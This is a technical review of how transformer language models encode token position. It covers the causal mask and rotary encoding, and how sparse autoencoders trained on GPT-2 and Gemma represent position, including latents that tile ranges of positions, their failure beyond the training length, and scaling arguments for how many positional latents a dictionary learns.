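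The collapse probably overstates how much later positions depend on the first four tokens. Deleting those tokens' values did much less damage, with a similarity of 0.84 and a perplexity of 12. Subtracting only the positional mean leaves the overall mean in place, and attention may then add a large amount of the overall mean to later tokens, because they attend heavily to the first ones. In a variant of TinyLlama with no position encoding, deleting the values lowered the similarity to −0.16, so the rotary model seems to depend less on its first tokens.

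The model uses the resulting signal. When Dong and colleagues removed the positional averages from the queries and keys, attention to the first tokens dropped sharply. The usual decline in attention with distance also weakened, even though the rotation remained in place.

### The shape of the signal

Song and Zhong's decomposition, which averages over texts to isolate position, allows a comparison between GPT-2 and a rotary model. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, they report these ranges:

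| Measure | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rank of the positional means | about 11–12 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Relative norm of the positional part | 0.76–0.84 | 0.07–0.21 |
| Overlap with context | 0.04–0.05 | 0.19–0.32 |

Llama 2's position signal also occupies few dimensions, but it is much weaker relative to the rest of the activation, so reconstructing it reduces an SAE's loss less. The signal's overlap with content is several times larger than in GPT-2, so a direction that carries position is more likely to also carry some information about the text's subject.

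Ning and colleagues plotted the positional signal in LLaMA-7B. They ran 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens through the model, scaled every activation to length 1, and averaged over passages and middle layers. In the first few principal components, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The later components show no visible pattern. In GPT-2 Large, the same method gives clear patterns in every pair of the first six components.

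The c/(c + i) example would produce roughly this pattern of a tail running into a cloud. But Ning and colleagues caution that their plots can't show whether the pattern comes from the rotation, from attention outputs becoming more alike as they average over more tokens, or from both.

The cloud may also be partly noise. An average over 64 texts still contains much of their content, and the differences between neighbouring positions should be smallest at late positions. Dong and colleagues averaged over about 500 times as many texts, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 22. This might explain why they could distinguish late positions in TinyLlama, although they also used a different model and looked at single layers.

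Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, avoided averaging by keeping the content constant. They repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times and recorded how Meta's Llama 4 Scout model represented the same token in each copy. The activations differed between copies, more so in deeper layers. Their similarity to the first copy rose and fell with distance rather than declining steadily.

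Huber and colleagues attribute the differences to rotary encoding, but the rotary formula can't produce them by itself, because the offsets within each copy are the same. If later copies could attend to earlier ones, the growing denominator could account for the differences. If the copies were isolated from each other, as the paper's discussion suggests, a purely rotary model should have given identical activations apart from rounding errors, but Scout is not purely rotary, since some of its layers have no position encoding. The experiment also used only one text, so it is weak evidence for a general positional curve.

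### Rotary encoding without a causal mask

If the causal mask is an important source of absolute position, a rotary model without one should have a weaker position signal. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small versions of NeoBERT with six layers and a limit of 512 tokens. They chose this type of model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, because it can't infer position from a causal mask. They then trained linear regressions to predict a token's position from its activation.

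With rotary encoding, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.32 across layers. With learned position embeddings, it was 0.99 in the first two layers and stayed above 0.8 until the last, where it dropped sharply. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the training task. In another version of the model, a similar drop occurred when the output layer had access to the position signal, but not when it could use only the part of the activation reserved for meaning.

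The rotary result fits the causal-mask explanation but doesn't isolate the mask's effect. Lequeu and colleagues did not train a causal rotary model for comparison, and a linear regression can miss a signal that follows a tightly curved path. Another version of NeoBERT, which adds a learned bias to attention for each range of distances, reached an R² of 0.50 without a mask, so some information about absolute position can enter by other routes. It may come from the ends of the text, where tokens have fewer neighbours on one side.

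The rotary model did much better at position within a sentence or other short segment, where R² rose from 0.29 in the first layer to 0.73 in the third. Punctuation may serve as a reference point, as the first token does in a causal model. If a head can detect the last full stop, the distance from there to the current token gives the position within the sentence.

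## What does a sparse autoencoder learn from GPT-2's position embeddings?

The input to GPT-2's first layer is just a token embedding plus a position embedding, so an SAE trained on these activations should ideally have some latents for tokens and others for positions. This makes the SAE's decomposition easier to judge than in a rotary model, where nobody knows in advance exactly what the position signal should look like. In the summer of 2024, Chughtai and Lau spent a few days checking whether one such SAE had learned separate latents for the two.

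### A case with a known answer

The layer-0 SAE comes from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), which released 12 SAEs, one for the input to each layer. It reconstructs the sum of the token and position embeddings. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists it with 24,576 latents and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bloom trained it on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty.

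The training texts were 128 tokens long, so training covered only the first 128 of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. Within that range, the SAE uses about 12 latents per token and accounts for 99.15% of the variance in the activations. When Bloom replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-2's prediction loss rose only from 3.3 to 3.32.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6.4 million ways to pair a token with one of the 128 positions. That is few enough to run every possible input through the SAE instead of relying on a sample of text.

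Before the ReLU, the value of latent i on one of these inputs is

w_i · x_tok + w_i · x_pos + b_i

where w_i is the latent's encoder direction, x_tok and x_pos are the two embeddings, and b_i is a constant. Every latent has this additive form. It responds to position alone if the first term barely changes from token to token, and to the token alone if the second term barely changes from position to position. Chughtai and Lau's hypothesis was that every latent belongs to one of these two groups.

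To find the positional ones, they gave each latent a score:

p_i = max over positions of (mean over tokens of f_i)

Here f_i is the latent's activation after the ReLU. Suppose one latent fires with strength 2 on every token from position 40 to 60. Its mean at position 50 is 2, and so is its score. A second latent fires with strength 10, but only on one word. Its mean at every position is 10 divided by 50,257, or about 0.0002.

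A high score isn't enough to identify a positional latent, because a latent that fired equally on every token at every position would also score highly. Chughtai and Lau therefore also plotted the high-scoring latents against position.

### About 50 latents for 128 positions

The scores fall off quickly after about 50 latents. Most of these 50 or so are position-range latents, whose activations vary little from token to token. Together they cover all 128 positions. When the active latents for any given token are plotted against position, the token latents appear as horizontal lines and the positional latents as a series of lower bumps.

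Chughtai and Lau conclude that the two groups are almost entirely separate (their post originally said "entirely"). This separation is easy in GPT-2 because its token and position embeddings are nearly perpendicular.

Each of the first few positions has at least one latent of its own, and some have several, while later positions share latents. The latents for early positions also activate more strongly, which gives them higher scores. Chughtai and Lau expected this pattern because GPT-2's position embeddings are more spread out at early positions.

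Before the ReLU, the positional latents trace something close to a sine wave as position increases, because the dot product of a fixed direction with a point moving along a helix is a wave plus a steady slope. The constant b_i can push most of the wave below zero, so only the crest remains after the ReLU. In this SAE, each wave rises above zero only once in the 128 positions, so each latent is active over a single range of positions.

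For example, take a hypothetical latent whose value before the ReLU is

2 cos(2π(t − 50)/200) − 1.5

at position t. It is positive only where the cosine exceeds 0.75, from about position 27 to position 73. Anyone who looked only at texts of 128 tokens would label it "positions 27 to 73", and the label would be accurate. But the wave repeats every 200 positions, so the latent would fire again from about 227 to 273.

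### What goes wrong after position 128

Chughtai and Lau found much the same thing when they extended their plots past the SAE's training length. Positional latents that had fired on one early range fired again at late positions, so the code for a late position resembled the code for a much earlier one.

The latents for a given token also have stable activations only up to position 128. After that, the activations become noisy, and latents for unrelated tokens start to fire. One latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fired on the word fragment "leep" when it occurred late in a text.

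At layer 0, the cause must be the position-table rows that were absent from the autoencoder's training, since nothing else in a token's input depends on its position. Chughtai and Lau distinguish two resulting errors. The decoder has no latents for these rows, so it can't reconstruct them. The encoder also never learned to keep them from activating its existing latents, so those latents can activate when they shouldn't.

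The second error seems to matter a lot, because the SAE's reconstruction is significantly worse than a random vector of similar length. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so its squared error is about twice the activation's squared length. An output of zero would have half that error. To do worse than the random vector, a reconstruction has to be longer than the original or point partly in the opposite direction. Spurious latents could easily make it too long. In tests of Bloom's SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens, the number of active latents, their total strength and the reconstruction error all climbed steeply after position 128.

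The problem first came up in the comments on Bloom's post. A reader who evaluated the SAEs on longer texts got far worse results than Bloom had reported, and could reproduce Bloom's figures only by cutting the texts to 128 tokens.

Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can severely reduce its accuracy. GPT-2 small normally gets 41.9% of 1,000 questions right on the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word after a passage of 20 sentences. Accuracy drops to about zero when an early layer's activations are replaced, while the same replacement in a late layer preserves about two-thirds of the original accuracy. On Lambada, a word-prediction test with shorter passages, replacing the early layers' activations does the least damage. The early SAEs are therefore the most sensitive to length, rather than poor in general.

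Position is a less certain explanation for the failures in later layers. Activations there are about ten times as large as at layer 0, so the original position embedding is a small part of them. But attention and feedforward blocks add their own positional information, which may also be unfamiliar to the SAE after position 128. Chughtai and Lau suggest that fine-tuning the SAE on a small number of longer texts might be enough to repair it, but they did not try this.

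### Do rotary models avoid the problem?

Chughtai and Lau play down the practical importance of this failure, because modern language models don't use learned position embeddings. They add that SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of models with rotary encoding, don't seem to have the same problem.

The evidence for this is thin. The remark probably comes from the same discussion under Bloom's post, where the reader who had found the problem plotted the results for an SAE on one layer of Pythia-70M. This SAE didn't deteriorate on longer texts. But it was also trained differently from Bloom's, on texts of varying length up to 128 tokens, with padding in front of the shorter ones. The reader offered both the model and the training as possible explanations and wasn't sure of either. Another commenter thought that changing either one would be enough. Someone would have to train SAEs on both models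 with the same texts to separate the two explanations.

There is still good reason to expect rotary models to do better. They have no position table with unfamiliar rows, and the positional signal they build up through the causal mask changes most over the first few tokens, so an SAE trained on short texts may already have covered most of the variation.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, which use rotary position embeddings, reports a pattern that fits this account. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs' reconstruction loss is close to zero at the first tokens, rises rapidly over the next few and then levels off. It levels off more gradually for the residual stream. But these measurements don't go beyond the context length the SAEs were trained on, so they can't confirm the remark about Pythia.

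### Position in GPT-2's later layers

Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, looked for traces of position in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small by averaging the activations of all the latents at each position, using Bloom's SAEs and a new set of TopK SAEs. The average was unusually high at the first token, then rose and fell with position.

The TopK SAEs produced two oscillations over 1,024 positions in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3. Cho connects the two oscillations with GPT-2's helix, which makes roughly two turns.

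Cho then ran GPT-2 with its position embeddings set to zero, and again with them shuffled across positions. The oscillation vanished both times. Shuffling is the better control because it keeps the same set of vectors and changes only their order. Both changes made GPT-2's predictions and the SAEs' reconstructions worse, although shuffling worsened them less. The oscillation's disappearance is good evidence that it depends on the order of the position embeddings.

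An oscillating average over the whole dictionary doesn't show that the later layers have position-range latents, because the average could also oscillate if position slightly raises or lowers the activations of many token latents. Cho's standard training texts were 128 tokens long, so about seven-eighths of each plot probably covers positions beyond that length, where Chughtai and Lau found that an SAE's latents misfire. Cho lists not training on full-length texts as a limitation of the study.

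Cho also speculates about why the frequency doubles in layers 1 to 3. In Bloom's SAEs for the early layers, the latents separate into a group with high activations and a group with low ones. Cho suggests that position features may be mainly active in these layers and cause the two groups to form in different subspaces, which would double the frequency. The separation could also come from latents that respond to single tokens, Cho notes.

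The doubling may have a simpler cause in the SAE itself. Suppose half the positional latents follow the positive part of a wave and the other half follow the negative part. After the ReLU, their sum is

max(0, cos θ) + max(0, −cos θ) = |cos θ|

which has two peaks in every cycle of the original wave. GPT-2 wouldn't need to double anything. Cho's averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but plots of individual latents might.

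*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a few latents from Bloom's SAE for layer 8. One fires on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never afterwards. Another fires on 9% to 22% of tokens late in the 128-token texts. Position therefore still affects some latents well past the early layers. But unlike the latents at layer 0, which fire regardless of the token, these fire on only some of the tokens in their range, which suggests that they combine position with something else. Chughtai and Lau had predicted such mixing, because attention combines information about content and position.

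Dorrell also applied the layer-8 SAE to activations from other layers. The latent for early positions fired on all of the first 40 tokens at layer 6, and the latent for late positions fired on at least 99% of tokens after position 40 at layer 4. Both encoder directions thus seem to follow position closely, and at layer 8 other information determines which tokens pass the threshold.

### Do coarse ranges lose information?

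A label such as "positions 40 to 60" doesn't distinguish position 50 from position 51. If GPT-2 relies on that difference, describing positions by range would leave out something important.

GPT-2 needs little precision in its position embedding table. Replacing each block of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring rows with the block's average barely changes the model's output, and performance starts to break down only with blocks of about 50 to 100 rows. With averaged rows, GPT-2 can still repeat "apple orange" in the right order, giving the correct first word a probability above 99%, even though words in the same block have identical position embeddings.

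The model's previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one, also keep working. They are useful for copying text, among other things. The clearest examples are in layers 2, 3 and 4, counting from 0, and their attention patterns remain nearly the same with blocks of ten.

The causal mask provides the missing precision through heads in the first layers that attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the previous-token head in layer 4, even when the position embeddings are left intact.

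By layer 2, GPT-2 has a new position signal, which is easiest to see in a text of one token repeated 1,024 times. Like the original, it is a helix, and it lies in nearly the same three dimensions but follows a different path. The previous-token head in layer 2 depends on this signal's precision, and averaging the signal in blocks of ten just before the head badly damages it.

The head relies on the difference between neighbours to find the previous token. Around the current position, its attention scores increase with position. The mask removes all tokens after the current one, and the head gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. The previous token is then the latest one left, so it scores highest. If ten tokens in a row have the same position signal, the scores no longer increase from one to the next. The head in layer 4 is affected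 much less because it mostly uses information that the earlier heads have already written into the residual stream.

A dictionary of coarse ranges would therefore be adequate at layer 0 but could be harmful at layer 2. However, the SAE encodes position more finely than its latents' labels suggest. A positional latent's activation rises and falls over its range, and where two ranges overlap, the ratio of the two activations can indicate the exact position. For instance, if one latent peaks at 50 and its neighbour at 60, position 52 would activate the first strongly and the second weakly. Averaging the rows discards this variation, so it is a stricter test than the SAE's own reconstruction.

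Bloom's figures also suggest that little is lost on short texts. At layer 2, replacing the activations with the reconstructions raises GPT-2's loss from 3.3 to 3.37. That increase includes every kind of error, so imprecise positions can't be raising the loss much overall. The imprecision mainly affects people who read the labels without checking the activation values.

### Does the number of latents grow with the dictionary?

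Chughtai and Lau studied a single SAE, with one dictionary size and one penalty, and they describe their post as an informal note. Their figure of about 50 latents has no error bars and depends on the score cutoff. Other SAEs may split up positional information differently. One for GPT-2 small has three latents that fire on between 34% and 63% of tokens and whose strengths depend on position, although they may also carry other information.

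The two researchers predicted that the number of positional latents would change in a regular way with the width of the dictionary. They also proposed position as a simple setting for studying feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of the prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, but they are not quite suitable because they are all for layer 8, where position and content are no longer cleanly separate.

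The closest substitute is an experiment on artificial data. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle, with an L1 penalty like Bloom's. SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, which the researchers call tiling. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs didn't tile, and extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss.

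GPT-2's input resembles the first case more closely, because each position always adds the same vector, so its length never varies. Tiling should therefore continue as the dictionary grows. But in a real SAE, positional latents compete for places in the dictionary with latents for thousands of tokens. Splitting positions into finer ranges slightly reduces the loss on many tokens, while adding a latent for a rare word greatly reduces it on very few. The growth in positional latents depends on this balance, which the circle can't reproduce.

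The number of positional latents might rise with dictionary size at first, then fall in extremely wide dictionaries. Dorrell shows that with an unlimited dictionary, the L1 objective has an optimal solution with one latent for every data point. At layer 0, a data point is a token at a position, so the dictionary would contain one latent for "bank" at position 7 and another for "bank" at position 8. Purely positional latents would no longer be necessary. With 128 positions, covering every combination would take about 6.4 million latents, more than 250 times as many as Bloom's SAE has. The initial rise would be quick to measure, since Bloom needed only about three hours to train an SAE of the size that Chughtai and Lau studied.

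## Why does a sparsity penalty favour latents for ranges of positions?

Latents that stay at zero on a token add nothing to an SAE's loss. A dictionary can therefore hold 50 latents for position without a higher penalty, as long as only one or two fire at a time. Three latents that fire on every token could describe the same curve more compactly, but their penalty would be higher. The difference depends on the type of penalty and can be calculated exactly for a circle.

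### Two codes for a circle

The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of GPT-2. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The SAE must reconstruct them from latents with non-negative strengths and decoder directions of length 1.

One solution uses four latents, which point right, up, left and down. The point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so the right or left latent supplies the first coordinate and the up or down latent supplies the second. The reconstruction is exact, and two latents are active at almost every point.

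The other solution spaces n latents evenly around the circle and activates only the nearest one. Each latent covers an arc that extends π/n to either side of its direction. At a point φ away from that direction, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. Averaged over the arc, this gives

error(n) = 1/2 − n sin(2π/n) / (4π) ≈ 3.29/n²

where 3.29 is π²/3 and the approximation holds for large n.

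Under an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, the four-latent code has a loss of 2λ and the tiled code has a loss of about λ + 3.29/n². Tiling saves λ but adds some error, so it has the lower loss once n exceeds about √(3.29/λ), or about 18 latents for λ = 0.01.

| Latents n | Error with one active | Total loss under L0, λ = 0.01 | Average L1 with two active neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 1.273 |
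| 8 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.0057 | 0.0157 | 1.006 |

The four-latent code has a total loss of 0.020 under the same L0 penalty, so it beats 8 tiles but loses to 24.

An L1 penalty depends on the sum of the latents' strengths. For the four-latent code this sum is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1 on the axes, 1.41 halfway between them and 4/π ≈ 1.27 on average. No exact code can get below 1, because the strengths are the lengths of steps that lead from the origin to a point at distance 1. The sum is close to 1 only if every active latent has almost the same direction as the point, so keeping it close to 1 everywhere requires a latent near every point.

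The last column of the table shows how fast this happens if the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly. Their average L1 is (n/π) tan(π/n), or about 1 + 3.29/n². Tiling can therefore lower the L1 penalty from 1.27λ to about λ, a reduction of at most 21%, and eight latents achieve four-fifths of it. Further latents keep lowering the penalty, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This fits the slow decline in loss that Michaud and colleagues observed in SAEs trained on a circle.

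The calculation depends on the SAE's design. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows mathematically that ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU and TopK to L0. Firing one latent instead of two reduces the penalty by λ under L0 and by 0.27λ under L1, but the SAE needs enough latents to keep the error low.

A ReLU SAE also has to switch gradually from one latent to the next. As a point moves around the circle, a latent's value before the ReLU is a cosine plus a constant, so its strength rises smoothly from zero at the edge of its arc. Neighbouring latents must overlap to cover the points near the edges. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes the same pattern for a different objective, related to clustering. Under that objective, the best code for a circle consists of overlapping responses, and with unlimited units each response is a cosine cut off at zero.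 GPT-2's positional latents have this shape too.

### From the circle to other curves

A latent can only stretch or shrink its decoder direction, so a single latent reconstructs points along a ray from the origin. (The SAE's constant offset can move the origin.) What matters for tiling is therefore how far a curve turns as seen from the origin. If its points lie at distance r and it sweeps out a total angle Θ, then n latents with one active at a time leave an average squared error of about

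r²Θ² / (12n²)

For the unit circle, r is 1 and Θ is 2π, which gives 3.29/n² again. The same reasoning works for any smooth curve, because a short enough piece of it is nearly straight.

If two neighbouring latents can be active together, the error falls much faster as the number of latents, n, grows. The pair can reconstruct any point in the wedge between their directions, and a smooth curve deviates from that wedge only by an amount proportional to the square of the latents' spacing. The squared error is therefore proportional to 1/n⁴. For the circle it is zero, because the circle lies in the same plane as the wedge.

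The compact code also gets more expensive when the curve occupies more dimensions. A curve that needs m perpendicular directions has up to m latents active at each point, or an L0 penalty of mλ. Tiling wins once n exceeds

rΘ / √(12(m − 1)λ)

A helix has m = 3. If the other values are the same as for the circle, the threshold drops from 18 latents to 13. The L1 saving can also grow. For points spread over a whole sphere in three dimensions, the strengths along the axes sum to 1.5 on average, so the possible saving is a third.

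*C²R* (2026) proves a related result for two latents that represent a feature and what remains of the activation. When reconstruction quality is equal, both L1 and TopK strictly favour splitting the feature, or letting a more specific latent absorb part of its role, over keeping the two latents perpendicular. The L1 part of the proof uses the same geometry as the circle, where two perpendicular steps are together longer than one diagonal. *C²R* attributes the problem to constraints that apply to each sample separately, and adds a training term that compares the latents across a batch and encourages each one to represent a complete feature.

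### What a TopK budget changes

In a TopK SAE, how much tiling helps depends on k, the number of latents that can be active at once. On the circle, tiling is unavoidable with k = 1, and every added latent lowers the error. With k = 2, four latents reconstruct every point exactly, so a fifth doesn't lower the error. Tiling therefore stops helping once k is large enough, whereas under an L1 penalty it always helps.

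In a real SAE, the k active latents have to represent everything about the token, including its position. With k = 12, three latents for position take up a quarter of the active latents on every token. If tiling reduces the three to one, the SAE can use the other two for content. The error that the next most useful latent would remove now plays the role of λ. This error is large when k is small and close to zero when k is large.

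A large budget doesn't encourage a compact set of latents either, because redundant latents can fire without penalty. In tests on artificial mixtures of curves and surfaces, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs came closest to spanning each shape with a small fixed group of latents when k was about 4, and did worse when k was smaller or larger. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) add in *Projecting Assumptions* that a fixed k can't adapt to features that need different numbers of dimensions.

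### Competition for latents

All the latents in the dictionary were available for the circle, but a real SAE has to divide its latents between position and words. Michaud and colleagues modelled this kind of division by adapting a theory from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which explains how a neural network of limited size should divide its capacity among many separate tasks.

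In the SAE version, feature i is present on a share p_i of tokens, and the SAE assigns n_i latents to it. L_i(n_i) is the average loss on that feature when it is present. The best SAE minimises

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where the n_i add up to N

and N is the size of the dictionary. To write the loss as this sum, Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. They acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions to some extent.

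If every feature is either present or absent, the first latent for a feature lowers the loss on it from 1 to λ, and a second does not lower it further. The best SAE with N latents therefore represents the N most common features, and a larger dictionary always represents more.

Curved features change this result, because additional latents keep lowering their loss. Suppose that frequencies fall as a power of rank, p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so p_i n_i^−(β+1) must be equal for all of them. This gives

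n_i ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the allocation declines slowly with rank, so the number of features that receive any latents grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of features found then grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features.

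A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues gave only the most common feature a slowly falling loss curve and made all the others on-or-off features with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the curved feature.

The simulation solves the allocation problem directly, without training an SAE. It shows which allocation would give the lowest loss, but a trained SAE might not reach that allocation.

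### Why variation in radius stops tiling

Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to study the loss curves. The result for points on a sphere resembled the result for a circle. For spheres in higher dimensions, the loss kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000.

They then let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, so the data filled a thick shell. The loss now levelled off at about two latents per dimension, for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Michaud and colleagues think the latents probably form a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. In two dimensions, this is the four-latent code from the circle.

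They don't explain in detail why the tiling stops, but the encoder's geometry may be the reason. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. Such a boundary can cut a short arc from a thin circle. But on a ring with an inner radius of 0.5 and an outer radius of 2, a latent that reaches the inner edge must have its boundary less than 0.5 from the origin. It then fires on at least 151 degrees of the outer edge, which is far too wide for a fine tiling.

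A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest. Hindupur and colleagues show that this rule divides the space by angle rather than distance, so the same latent can cover a narrow wedge at every radius. TopK SAEs might therefore keep tiling where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stop, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK SAEs on the shells.

They consider variation in radius more realistic, because it corresponds to features that occur with different intensities. This variation has also appeared in circular features of real language models. They call the variation "probably the strongest argument" against a harmful build-up of latents on manifolds.

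### Are real SAEs affected?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows α or β for a real model. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, firing frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.74 for one SAE and −0.57 for the other. They took this to mean that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7, assuming each latent matches one feature.

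That reading seems to be a mistake. In their model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, between about −0.4 and −0.3. A negative α would put the SAEs well outside the regime where latents pile up, at least over the range they measured. But tiling distorts the estimate, because it replaces one common feature with many rarer latents. They also estimated α from how language models' own losses fall with size, and got values between 0.07 and 0.34.

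They measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres in six to eight dimensions, which is lower than Brill's theory would suggest. For a D-dimensional manifold, the error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/D) if each piece of the approximation is constant and n^(−4/D) if each piece is linear. With seven dimensions, the slower of these rates has an exponent of about 0.29. The L1 penalty probably explains part of the gap, because the measured loss includes it and tiling can't reduce it below about λ.

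If an SAE places a large number of latents on a low-dimensional manifold, many of their decoder directions should also be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found few. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, each of those neighbours was dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, and might be the remains of an abandoned tiling. An SAE for a vision model had a larger share of near-identical latents, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

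More recent measurements don't show which regime applies. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At three layers of the smaller model, they could separate the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows from the part that remains. With 50 active latents, the shrinking part fell with an exponent of 0.38 to 0.40. In the allocation model, the total loss falls with whichever of α and β is smaller, so this figure is compatible with either regime.

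Zaher and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for dimension. A few more latents should therefore quickly improve the reconstruction of a one-dimensional curve such as position, and adding more after that should help little, although the experiment didn't include manifolds that simple.

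### What the model predicts for position

Every token has a position, so p is 1, higher than for any word. Latents should therefore come to represent position early, before the dictionary has covered rare words.

The model wasn't built for a feature like position, however, since Michaud and colleagues assume that every feature is absent from most tokens. The sum of p_i L_i(n_i) is still valid for a feature with p_i = 1 if the features' subspaces are perpendicular. But 768 dimensions can't hold thousands of perpendicular subspaces, so some must overlap. Overlap usually does little harm because two rare features seldom occur together, but position occurs with every other feature. This is less of a problem at GPT-2's input, where the token and position embeddings are nearly perpendicular. TopK autoencoders are harder to fit into the model because they limit the number of active latents per token,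 so each latent used for position leaves one fewer for content.

A curve has one dimension, so Brill's exponents give β = 2 with constant pieces and 4 with linear ones. The circle also gave a β of 2, under both L0 and L1. These values are far above all the estimates of α. Position should therefore attract many latents at first and then a shrinking share of the dictionary, so it is not expected to take over.

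The model also gives a rough estimate of that number for GPT-2's input. Suppose that position goes once around a circle of radius 1, that each token needs its own latent, and that token frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as in Zipf's law. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the one at rank 24,500 then makes up about 3.6 tokens per million. Adding a latent for it lowers the loss by about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × (1 − λ). Adding a positional latent to n existing ones lowers an L1 loss by about 6.58λ/n³. The two gains are equal at n ≈ 59 for λ = 0.1 and n ≈ 27 for λ = 0.01. Under L0, with one positional latent active, they are equal at n ≈ 125.

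Chughtai and Lau counted roughly 50 latents in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, which is within this range. The match only weakly supports the model, because n depends on a cube root, so an input that was wrong by a factor of ten would change n by a factor of only about 2.2. The model also assumes one latent per token, but this SAE uses about 12 at a time.

The rate at which the number of positional latents grows with dictionary size would be a better test. Under the same assumptions, that number is proportional to the cube root of the dictionary size. An SAE an eighth as wide, with 3,072 latents, should have about 25 positional latents instead of 50. In wider SAEs, the number should not exceed 128, because the SAE's training texts had only 128 positions to tell apart.

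The model also predicts how the latents should be spaced along the curve. Where neighbouring positions are farther apart on the curve, the latents should be closer together in the text. Minimising the total error makes the number of latents per position proportional to the distance between neighbouring positions raised to the power 2/3, so if that distance is eight times as large, there are four times as many latents per position. This agrees in direction with GPT-2, whose early positions are the most widely spaced and have their own latents, but nobody has checked the exponent.

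Chughtai and Lau say that later positions share latents because neighbouring position embeddings are very similar and the sparsity penalty discourages similar latents. The circle supports the first reason more than the second. Two similar latents that fire at different positions incur no higher penalty than a single latent that covers both. The L1 penalty is also the same if the two fire together at half strength. Because neighbouring embeddings are so similar, using a latent to separate two positions lowers the loss less than using it for another word.

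## How does position appear in dictionaries trained on rotary models?

The main evidence on position in a rotary model's SAEs comes from Sun and colleagues, who studied why SAEs trained for sparsity still contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, they found that some of these latents track position along a single direction, unlike the many latents at GPT-2's input that each fire on a short range of positions. But their method could easily have missed latents that fire on such ranges.

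### Dense latents that track distance

The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* and had about 16,000 latents per layer. Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected every activation onto the decoder direction of each dense latent. The projection is a signed number measuring how far the activation extends in that direction. They used it instead of the latent's own activation because they suspected the direction carries positional information even on tokens where the latent stays below its JumpReLU threshold.

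They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the projection and the distance from three kinds of boundary. This measure replaces each value with its rank, so ρ is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, even if the rise isn't linear. A latent counts as tracking a distance if |ρ| is above 0.4.

| Kind of latent | Distance from | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Context-tracking | Start of the text | Throughout the model |
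| Paragraph-tracking | Last newline | Mostly before layer 10 |
| Sentence-tracking | Last full stop | Mostly before layer 10 |

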